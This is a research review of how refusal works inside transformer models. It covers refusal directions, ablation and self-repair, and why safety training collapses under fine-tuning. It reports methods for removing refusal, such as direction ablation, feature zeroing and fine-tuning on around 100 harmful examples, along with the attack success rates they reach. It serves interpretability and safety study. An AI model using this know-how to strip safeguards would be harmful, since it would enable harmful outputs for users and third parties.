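Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, studied which larger parts of the model write the refusal direction, treating all the heads of a layer as one component and its MLP as another. They first removed the direction from the output of every component before a chosen layer. Then they restored the components one at a time, starting with those that mattered least, and stopped when restoring another would have lowered the attack success rate by more than five points.

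Between 28% and 48% of the components remained in the set, depending on the model (11 of 29 in Phi4-Mini). Removing the refusal direction from those components alone had 88% to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Attention made the largest individual contributions, while those of the MLPs were smaller and more spread out. In Qwen3-4B, two of the MLPs in the set had outputs that pointed against that direction.

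The signal was also concentrated within the vectors. About half of the entries in the residual stream reproduced most of the effect. When the researchers randomly rotated the direction and kept the same number of entries, the effect nearly vanished.

Siu and colleagues then tried the reverse, removing the direction only from the components outside the set. The attack success rate was 1.6% in Gemma2-2B and 3.3% in Phi4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral-Small-3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. They suggest that the last two models encode refusal more redundantly. But with working backups, a model would keep refusing after either group of components lost the direction, and in Qwen3-4B each removal alone broke refusals. That fits better with both groups adding to a single total that has to be high enough for the model to refuse.

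*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) gave an early estimate that about 3% of a model's weights are critical to safety, which would be 240 million weights in a model with eight billion. The percentage measures how concentrated the dependence is, but not whether those weights belong to one pathway or several.

### The same training with a different seed

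A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Chang and colleagues tested whether models that differ only in the seed refuse in the same way. They took small, one-billion-parameter models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds per dataset. They then gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds, which produced 150 models, and tested these on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

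Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their per-prompt failure rates. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it to 0.779. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on the particular pretraining run than on the data.

The researchers examined the internals of twelve models trained on the same data, which came from three pretraining runs with four seeds each for the later training. Removing each model's own refusal direction raised the share of plainly harmful prompts it did not refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%, so each model depended heavily on a single direction.

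These directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between models from the same pretraining run and −0.021, nearly a right angle, between models from different runs. The low similarity alone does not show that the mechanisms differ, because separate runs can use different directions for the same role.

To correct for this, Chang and colleagues computed a rotation that lined up the two models' activations on the same instructions. Without this rotation, removing another run's refusal direction had practically no effect. After rotation, removing it had on average 90% of the effect of removing the model's own direction, and the rotated direction passed the test they had set in advance in 11 of the 12 models. When they computed the rotation from mismatched instructions, the average effect was only 4%.

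The different runs therefore seem to have produced similar mechanisms. It is less certain how similar they are, because for some models the rotation appeared to depend on chat-format tokens that every prompt shares. Chang and colleagues conclude only that the direction can be transferred to another model. They do not claim that it becomes the same as that model's original refusal direction.

They also tested whether the refusal direction explains why the runs fail on different jailbreaks. For each prompt, they set the component of one model's activations along its refusal direction to match the value in a model from another run. Models from separate runs agree less than models from the same run, and this change closed about 49% of that gap. When they used values from the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than they had before any change. The rest of the gap could come from other mechanisms,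 or from the same direction at layers and tokens they didn't change.

The results mean that a map of where refusal is carried in a model from one pretraining run may not hold for the next. Repeating only the safety training with another seed hardly changes the refusal direction, so it is unlikely to add variety. But the comparisons cover only one direction per model, so they don't show whether some runs have more refusal pathways than others.

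### Why many directions need not be many pathways

These methods support different conclusions, and none of them alone is enough to count the pathways that produce refusal. A classifier that predicts refusal from activations shows that the activations contain this information, whether or not later components use it. Ranking heads or weights identifies candidates for causal tests. Adding a direction to the activations shows whether the rest of the model can turn it into a refusal, and removing it shows whether refusal depends on it when the rest of the model is intact.

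Suppose that a harmful request produces a signal of strength 1 along each of two directions, u and v, and that a harmless request produces none. The model could use them in several ways:

- **Chain:** one component reads u and writes v, and the model refuses if v is present.
- **Sum:** the model refuses if the two strengths add up to at least 1.5.
- **Two pathways:** the model refuses if either strength reaches 0.5.

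| Arrangement | Enough u or v added to a harmless request | u or v removed from a harmful request | Both removed from a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Sum | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Two pathways | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

Adding a direction gives the same result whether the directions form a chain, a sum or a backup, so it cannot identify a backup. In the refusal cones, removing any one direction was enough to suppress refusal, which fits a chain or a sum.

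Qwen3-8B looks more like a model with two pathways. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Thomas Winninger used a method that finds the directions along which a classifier's output changes fastest, then removed up to five of them from the model. The attack success rate was 20% with one direction removed, 62% with three and 73% with five. Removing only later directions and leaving the first in place was much less effective, and removing up to ten random directions did not reduce refusals.

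A single mechanism could produce the same pattern if the researcher's estimate of its direction were slightly off. Suppose the true refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first estimate and the rest of it lies along the later estimates. Removing the first estimate leaves a signal of 0.6, and removing the later ones leaves 0.8. If 0.5 is enough for a refusal, the model still refuses after either removal but not after both.

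The evidence for this explanation is mixed. If the first direction was just a poor estimate, a better search should find a single direction that is enough. The method behind the refusal cones optimizes for the effect directly and reached only 23% with one direction, which is evidence against a simple estimation error. But it also reached only 34% with five, so the number of directions that seem necessary depends on the method. The steering results fit poorly with separate pathways, because adding the first direction induced refusals but adding the third or fourth had no meaningful effect.

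Refusal may be even harder to remove from larger models. No method that Winninger tried raised attack success above 19% in Qwen3-14B, even with five directions removed. This could mean that the model has many backup refusal mechanisms or that the methods missed what carries refusal.

Winninger considers measurement the study's main problem. A judge's score can change with its instructions, and even a human grader may struggle to score an answer in which the model agrees to explain something dangerous but gets the main ingredient wrong, making the explanation harmless.

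## Testing whether refusal has backups: ablation and self-repair

If refusal survives an ablation, the ablated part may have a backup, or it may never have contributed to refusal. Researchers mostly tell these cases apart with methods developed on tasks simpler than refusal, such as completing a factual sentence.

### Direct and total effect

A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, a token's logit is nearly a sum too, with one term for each head and MLP.

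A component's direct effect is the change in the logit from replacing its output while holding every other component's output fixed. Its total effect is the change when later components can respond to the replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) borrowed these definitions from research on causal inference.

The total harm from removing a useful component should be at least as large as the direct harm, because later components also lose an input they may need. If the total is smaller, something later in the model has compensated for part of the harm. McGrath and colleagues did not expect this compensation, but found it for most prompts and layers.

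### The Hydra effect

Their model had seven billion parameters and the same design as DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the start of a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, and tracked the logit of the most likely next word. To ablate an attention layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. This removes the information about the current prompt but keeps the layer's output realistic, unlike replacing it with zeros.

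When they ablated attention layer 18 in this way, attention layer 20 contributed much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Several late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading word also lowered it less after the ablation.

In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Their relative contributions changed with depth. After an ablation at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the restoration came from MLPs subtracting less rather than from another attention layer taking over.

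McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot explain it there. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which rewards the network for having backups, and researchers had suggested it as the explanation for self-repair in an earlier model. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor networks that can cope, but they did not test this. Ordinary safety training does not reward backups either, but their result suggests that refusal may still have some.

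### Repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, in several families of models, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect.

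In a hypothetical example, a model has read a harmful request and is about to choose the first word of its reply. The logit of "I", which opens many of its refusals, is 6.0, and one head contributes 2.0 of that. Ablating the head lowers the logit to 5.2.

Δlogit = 5.2 − 6.0 = −0.8

ΔDE = 0 − 2.0 = −2.0

self-repair = −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2

The rest of the model has compensated for 60% of the drop in the logit of "I". If the logit of "Sure" is 4.5, the model still begins a refusal. Without the repair, the logit of "I" would have fallen to 4.0, below that of "Sure". A researcher who looked only at the reply would conclude that the head did not matter.

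The 1.2 could be made up of 0.6 from a later head that now contributes more, 0.4 from neurons that now lower the logit less, and 0.2 from normalization. Only the later head is a backup in the everyday sense.

Normalization rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits, dividing it by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points the same way as the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and what remains contributes more to the logits. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Since normalization scales all tokens' logits by roughly the same factor, it cannot by itself raise the logit of "I" above that of "Sure".

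When neurons subtract less after a head is removed, Rushing and Nanda call the effect anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the important neurons vary with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens.

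Repair also rarely restored the whole effect on average, and it varied greatly from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens the model did better after the ablation. Testing for refusal backups on only a handful of prompts could therefore easily produce a false positive or a false negative.

Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads may be able to do the same job. The earliest would do it and leave a signal that it is done. If that head were removed, the signal would be missing and a later head would do the job instead. Refusal could work like this, with some heads that can trigger a refusal but usually don't. However, Rushing and Nanda also note that some heads that do basic copying do not seem to have a replacement.

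### Backups and counterweights

Components that merely subtract less after an ablation may account for much of what looks like repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then turned the signal in these neurons down gradually instead of deleting it. A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Most later components instead followed something close to a straight line:

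E(λ) = own + γλ

E is how much the later component supports the correct verdict, and γ is the slope of E against the signal strength λ. The signal strength is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, which pushes harder against the correct verdict as the signal grows. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

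A counterweight can be useless as a backup. If own is −0.1 and γ is −0.4, the component contributes −0.5 in the intact model and −0.1 after the ablation. The verdict gains 0.4, which looks like repair, although the component never supported the verdict. If own is +0.3 and γ is unchanged, the component contributes −0.1 before the ablation and +0.3 after it, so it does support the verdict after the ablation. These numbers are also invented, and Ahmad and colleagues did not study refusal.

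*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote on ordinary text, even when nothing has been ablated. A layer corrects more when the previous layer's output is stronger. If a researcher ablates a layer, the next layer therefore corrects less, and the researcher may mistake this for compensation.

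The best evidence for components that really take over comes from GPT-2 small, an old model with 12 layers. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must name Mary as the recipient. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for writing the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three only reduces Mary's lead over John from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight other heads roughly triple their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals.

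Gong and colleagues also removed the three main heads while holding the other eight at their outputs from the intact model. Mary's lead shrank by a further 0.57, so the rise in the other heads' output had been limiting the loss.

Ahmad and colleagues disagree that the backups in this circuit were dormant. Seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights that were already active before any ablation. For a model's safety, it matters more whether the remaining components can perform the function of the ablated ones, and in this circuit they largely could.

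### Silent features in refusal

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for dormant parts of the refusal mechanism in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to describe a model's activations on each token as a combination of a few features from a long list, with the rest at zero. Each feature is a direction in the activations and often corresponds to a recognizable topic or pattern in text.

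For each of 861 harmful prompts, they searched for a small set of features that the model needed in order to refuse. They started from features close to the refusal direction and dropped those that had little influence on whether the reply began with "I". This left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Setting them to zero led Gemma to answer about 33% of the prompts harmfully and Llama about 70%. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen active features on each prompt, which produced harmful answers to five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama.

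Of the ablated features, 1,656 of Gemma's 2,538 and 77 of Llama's 110 were already at zero. When Prakash and colleagues left these silent features out of the ablation, the number of prompts with harmful answers fell from roughly 280 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 600 to 372 in Llama, even though setting a feature to zero should change nothing if it is already there.

They conclude that the silent features switch on when the active ones are ablated. Suppose feature A is active in an early layer and feature B is silent in a later one. Ablating A activates B, so the model still refuses, but ablating both leaves no feature to take over. In this account the silent features are backups, like genes that become more active after a related gene fails.

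When Prakash and colleagues ablated only Llama's active features, 74% of the inactive ones became active. About 97% of these became active on the marker that opens the text. This is a problem for their explanation, because the marker comes before the request and these models can't attend to later text. Nothing at that position can depend on whether the request is harmful, so the features that became active there were reacting to the ablation alone. Gemma's features became active on a wider range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16% of the activity.

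The silent features may still be related to refusal. When the researchers forced them on at the opening marker and asked Gemma about the benefits of meditation, it replied that meditation was potentially harmful. At higher strengths, it said that meditation was illegal and that it would not answer. Llama produced only garbled text containing the word "no".

The result has other possible explanations:

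- **Reconstruction error.** An autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately. Prakash and colleagues added the missing part back in after each ablation, so the model did not lose it, but any refusal signal in that part escaped the ablation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an autoencoder that captured only half of the variance in the activations behind refusals, and warns that the features it found may not correspond neatly to real ones. If one real feature is spread over two entries in the list, zeroing the first may make the second fire. A single mechanism would then look like a mechanism and its backup.
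- **Off-distribution activations.** Zeroing many features can produce activations unlike anything the model or the autoencoder met in training, and Rushing and Nanda warn that models may then behave erratically. Most of the features that Prakash and colleagues found appeared to concern punctuation and programming constructs, so the ablation may have disturbed more than refusal.
- **Activity during the reply.** A feature that is silent while the model reads the prompt may fire while it writes the answer. Ablating it would then matter even without any compensation. In their closer analysis, Prakash and colleagues kept only prompts on which ablating the silent features alone had some effect, and features that stayed at zero throughout could not have had one.

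They found a second set of features through its interactions with the first. In Llama, ablating only this second set produced harmful answers on 330 of 372 prompts. If the two sets were backups for each other, the first should have kept the model refusing. In Gemma, ablating the second set alone produced harmful answers on only eight prompts, but that could simply mean the set mattered little.

The silent features affect the outcome, at least under this kind of ablation. It is still unclear whether they form a second pathway that could produce a refusal by itself.

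### Searching again after a removal

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tried to uncover backups by repeating their search. In each of ten models that accept both text and images, they looked for neurons that raised the probability of refusing harmful text, and kept those whose removal had a clearly larger effect than removing control neurons. They then held all the confirmed neurons at their average value for safe requests and searched the altered model again, for three rounds in total.

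The first round found only 38% to 78% of the neurons eventually confirmed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. In one version of Qwen3.5-9B, the second round found 55 neurons, more than the 50 found in the first.

Li and colleagues regard the neurons found later as backups that the earlier neurons had masked. Some may be, but others could be ordinary neurons with weaker effects that narrowly missed the first cutoff or had not yet been tested, since each round checked a limited number of candidates. Gong and colleagues' method could help separate these cases because it ranks each component by how much the effect of removing it grows once the main components are gone. That growth should be large for a backup and close to zero for a weak but independent contributor.

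On direct harmful requests, removing all the neurons found in three rounds cut Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate from 93% to 6%, but Qwen3.5-9B's only from 98% to 90%. Qwen3.5-9B may have further backups, or its refusals may depend on something that a search for single neurons cannot find.

Other results show little sign of compensation. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes a chain in which some heads detect harm, certain neurons pass the signal on, and later heads write the refusal. As the researchers removed more of the detecting heads or the neurons, the later heads' contribution fell quickly and steadily, which did not happen when they removed random sets of the same size. If the model had another way to detect harm, it did not prevent this drop.

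### A test for backups

A convincing test combines several of these methods. Researchers should choose the candidates on one set of prompts and test them on another.

1. **Remove each candidate alone.** The attack success rate shows whether the model still refuses. The gap between the logits of typical refusal and compliance openings can reveal a loss that is too small to change the reply.
2. **Remove the candidates together.** If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the single effects, the candidates can cover for one another. To find out whether any of them is sufficient alone, researchers also have to leave one in place and remove all the others.
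3. **Search the altered model again.** Repeating the search can uncover a mechanism that the first one hid. Coalson and Hong likewise searched again after each round of training.
4. **Repeat the removals on random components.** The control sets should match the candidates in number, depth and the general damage that their removal causes.
5. **Check that the output stays coherent.** The altered model should answer harmless requests normally, and a judge should read its answers to harmful ones instead of just looking for refusal phrases.

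The second step needs the extra check because spare capacity can produce a joint effect. Suppose three heads each add 1 toward a refusal, and the model refuses if the total reaches 1.5. Removing one head leaves 2, so the model still refuses. Removing two leaves 1, so it complies. The joint removal changes the model's behavior even though no head compensates for another and none is sufficient alone.

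Because single removals miss backups, researchers need another way to choose which components to remove together. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes a case in which an output needs only one of two components, so restoring either one to a run that lacks both brings the output back. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends combining removal and restoration, since removals cannot fully recover arrangements in which any one part is enough, and restorations cannot fully recover arrangements in which every part is necessary. For refusal, a researcher could copy a component's activity from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one. The components that trigger a refusal would be candidates for joint removal.

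Controls can overturn a striking result. Kwon studied a small Qwen model that had been giving harmful answers because someone had written the first words of its reply. Replacing its activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts restored refusal in every case, but so did the average from harmless prompts, so the intervention had merely disrupted the reply. For a particularly strict control, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random trios of heads and selected the 16 that best matched the three main heads in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. Removing these trios revealed the known backups no better than chance.

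The coherence check catches ablations that reduce refusals by breaking the model. When Li and colleagues removed 500 directions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals fell by 27 percentage points, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by more than 1,000%. An ablation can also change the wording of refusals without changing the decision to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that ablating certain features in a late layer of Gemma-2-9B replaced "I cannot provide instructions" with warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". A judge that only looks for phrases like "I cannot" would count such a warning as a harmful answer.

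For two candidates, A and B, the main outcomes have these meanings:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Removing A alone ends refusal, while controls and harmless requests are unaffected | Refusal depends on A, and A has no working backup |
| Neither removal alone ends refusal, but removing both does | A and B can cover for each other, or they share spare capacity |
| Refusal survives the removal of both, and a new search finds C, whose removal then ends it | C is a further backup, or the first search found only part of the mechanism |
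| Refusal survives, and a new search finds nothing | The search missed what carries refusal |
| Random removals have the same effect, or harmless answers become garbled | The ablation caused general damage, so the test says nothing about backups |

If the second outcome occurs, researchers can test for self-repair by removing A while holding B at its output in the intact model. If the model stops refusing, B had to contribute more to maintain refusal. If it still refuses, B was already contributing enough, and the model has a backup that works without self-repair.

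### Newer models

Refusal can be hard to remove for reasons other than backups. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer model in each of five pairs and found that removal had not become uniformly harder. After edits based on refusal directions, the difference in retained refusal ranged from 1 percentage point lower in the newer model to 37 points higher. Young mentions self-repair as a possible reason models resist such edits but did not measure it.

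## Measuring what fine-tuning does to refusal, and why it gives way

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained chat models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and about 100 pairs were enough to undo the refusals. Even ordinary instruction data weakened refusal. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* recounts both findings. Researchers have since proposed several explanations. Four of them trace the weakness to the first words of the reply, the last layers of the network, the curvature of the training loss, or the model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behavior.

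### What 100 harmless examples can do

The rise to 85.7% was the worst of several cases that Guo and colleagues measured. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each in three versions: as released, after extra training on 256 safety examples, and after extra training on about 10,000. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each version on harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The table gives the attack success rate and the MMLU score, both averaged over two random seeds. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

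| Model | Attack success: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
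| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% | 73.7% | 68.7% | 48.5% |

Guo and colleagues call the loss of general ability mild. That is fair for Qwen, which lost 3 to 5 points on MMLU after 100 examples, but Llama lost about 14 to 16. The Qwen results are therefore better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile. After 5,000 examples Llama was close to guessing, so its attack success rate at that point was measured on a badly damaged model.

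LoRA did much less harm than full fine-tuning, with attack success rates of 0.1% to 24.5% after 100 examples and 9.1% to 58.8% after 5,000. But in TamperBench, LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful data were about equally damaging. Limiting the update seems to help mainly when the training isn't aimed at removing refusal.

Fine-tuning can also break guard models, which screen requests on behalf of another model. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 Alpaca examples and tested each on 20 harmful prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 17 of the 20 to refusing none. All its outputs were ambiguous, matching neither the keywords for refusal nor those for compliance. The distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts also fell to zero, which looks more like a general breakdown than a loss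 of safety alone. A guard in that state is useless, but its failure is not comparable to that of a chat model that begins to answer harmful questions.

### The first few tokens

Safety-trained models open their refusals in only a few ways. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mainly changes these opening tokens. They call this shallow alignment.

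They took harmful requests with harmful answers already written, and compared a safety-trained model with its base model, the version before safety training, at each token of the answer. The measure was the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(v) · log[p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here p is the safety-trained model's probability for the next token and q is the base model's, given the request and the answer so far. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. Suppose only two tokens are possible at the start of the reply, and the safety-trained model assigns them probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, while the base model assigns 0.30 and 0.70. The divergence is about 1.09. If the safety-trained model later assigns 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model assigns 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is about 0.005.

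In both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence between the safety-trained and base models was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

Ordinary safety training has little reason to go deeper. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

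P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Making the first factor tiny is enough. People do not normally write training examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that almost always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one.

Fine-tuning can undo refusal quickly. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The gradient on a target token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so unlikely tokens get the largest gradients. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.01, its gradient has size 0.99, compared with 0.1 for a later token with a probability of 0.9. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that the gradients,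 and the resulting changes in the model's predictions, were largest at the first few tokens.

They then tested what happens if the opening cannot move far. Their modified objective multiplies each token's ordinary gradient by a weight:

w = 2σ(β · log[p_old / p_new])

p_old is the probability that the original safety-trained model gives the target token, p_new is the current probability, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was. A larger β makes it shrink faster. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's probability rises tenfold, its weight falls to about 0.02 with β = 2 but only to 0.89 with β = 0.1. The opening soon stops changing, while the rest of the reply trains almost normally.

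| Fine-tuning data | Model | Attack success, ordinary objective | Attack success, constrained objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 harmful examples | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of an "absolutely obedient" persona | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmless dialogue summaries | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.4% | 3.2% |

The constraint lowered the quality score on the summarization task only slightly, from 51.7 to 50.1. The experiment is stronger evidence than the divergence pattern because the researchers changed one thing and most of the damage disappeared. But the objective protects only models whose provider controls the training. It also leaves the model free to learn harmful content in later tokens, so a low attack success rate may mean only that the model still opens with a refusal.

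Shallowness cannot fully explain why refusal gives way under fine-tuning either. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening. This reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

### The last layers

Guo and colleagues traced the failure mainly to the last layers. They describe it as a breakdown of output routing, the step that turns the recognition of harm into a refusal. This explanation is compatible with shallow alignment, since the model finalizes the first token of its reply in the last layers.

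Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix, which describes how sensitive a behavior is to small changes in the weights. For a block of weights, such as one MLP matrix in one layer, they computed a gradient g for each harmful prompt. The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability of a refusal. Then

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ, summed over N prompts

sharpness = largest eigenvalue of F = the maximum of (1/N) Σ (g · v)² over all directions v of length one

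Sharpness is therefore the average squared effect of a small step in the most sensitive direction. For example, if a block has two weights and the gradients for two prompts are (3, 1) and (3, −1), F has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sharpness is then 9, and the most sensitive direction accounts for 90% of the diagonal's total.

In the released model, the top direction accounted for 49.1% of the measured total for refusals and 27.1% for answers to science questions, where the total included the 64 largest eigenvalues of each block. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix. Sharpness for the science answers rose only 1.2-fold in that matrix.

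These measurements may have simpler explanations. Refusals resemble one another more than science answers do, which could by itself make their gradients line up. The loss of refusals could also have caused the rise in sharpness. When a model gives a refusal token a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit is 0.01, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.5. Once squared, these gradients differ by a factor of 2,500. Sharpness computed from refusals would therefore tend to rise whenever a model stopped refusing. Guo and colleagues compared the models before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot tell whether the rise in sharpness or the loss of refusals came first.

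They also copied activations between the two models. For each harmful prompt, they computed a refusal margin, which is the highest logit among a set of refusal tokens minus the highest among a set of compliance tokens. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer activations with those of the safety-trained model restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse replacement made the safety-trained model's margin negative.

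The 96.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a model computes its logits directly from the residual stream after the final layer. Copying that state should therefore carry over nearly all of the difference, wherever it arose. The results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying their states had a smaller effect, which grew with depth. The later layers of the fine-tuned model evidently pulled even a state copied from the original model back toward compliance, although they could also draw on the fine-tuned model's own activations at earlier tokens. Swapping only the weights of the last few layers between the models would be a cleaner test.

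Refusal also came back quickly. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry", with no further training, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's internal representation of harm intact.

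The effect of the fixed opening is weak evidence that anything from safety training survived, because it also appears in base models, which have had no safety training. When Qi, Panda and colleagues started base models' replies with "I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 16.4% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 8.7% in Gemma-7B. Models learn from ordinary text that a refusal seldom continues with the thing refused. The recovery from ten examples is stronger evidence, but to interpret it we would need to know how many examples a base model needs to learn to refuse.

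### Curvature

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that unrelated training can be expected to miss refusal only at the start, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. The initial miss is expected because a model has so many weights. If refusal depends on 100 directions in a space of a billion weights, a random update puts on average one ten-millionth of its squared length into them.

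An invented model with two weights shows how. The new task depends mainly on x, and refusal depends on y. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L(x, y) = −x − c·x·y

At the starting point (0, 0), the steepest way down is along x, so the first step leaves y alone. But the push on y is c·x, which grows as x does. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is ½λy², it comes to

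damage ≈ λc²t⁴ / 8

Training for twice as long does 16 times the damage. For a while nothing seems to happen, and then refusal fails quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version under three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition. Refusal must depend strongly on a small number of directions, the first fine-tuning gradient must be nearly orthogonal to them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must bend the training path toward them. Early in training, the damage then grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. Harmful examples cause damage even without this curvature, because their gradients overlap with those directions from the start, and that damage grows with the square of training time.

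If they are right, a common defense has a weakness. It identifies the sensitive directions and removes them from the fine-tuning updates. With a fixed set of directions, this would protect refusal only at first, because both the gradient and the sensitive directions change during training.

Springer and colleagues call the degradation inevitable, but the theorem makes it so only where the third condition holds, and they did not measure that condition because the computation was too expensive. Instead, they fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion on seven datasets, and computed

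overlap = ΔWᵀ F ΔW

ΔW is the total change in the weights, written as one long vector and compressed by a random projection, and F is the Fisher matrix for safe replies. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was high for harmful data, bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but low for most harmless data. It did not single out a set of 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers' method had picked as damaging. With LoRA, the overlap had no clear relationship to harmfulness.

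The overlap shows where the weights ended up, but not that curvature caused them to move there. Neither of the paper's two experiments tested the fourth-power law. Researchers could test it on a small model by saving the model after every few updates and checking whether movement in the sensitive directions starts near zero and then grows with the square of time.

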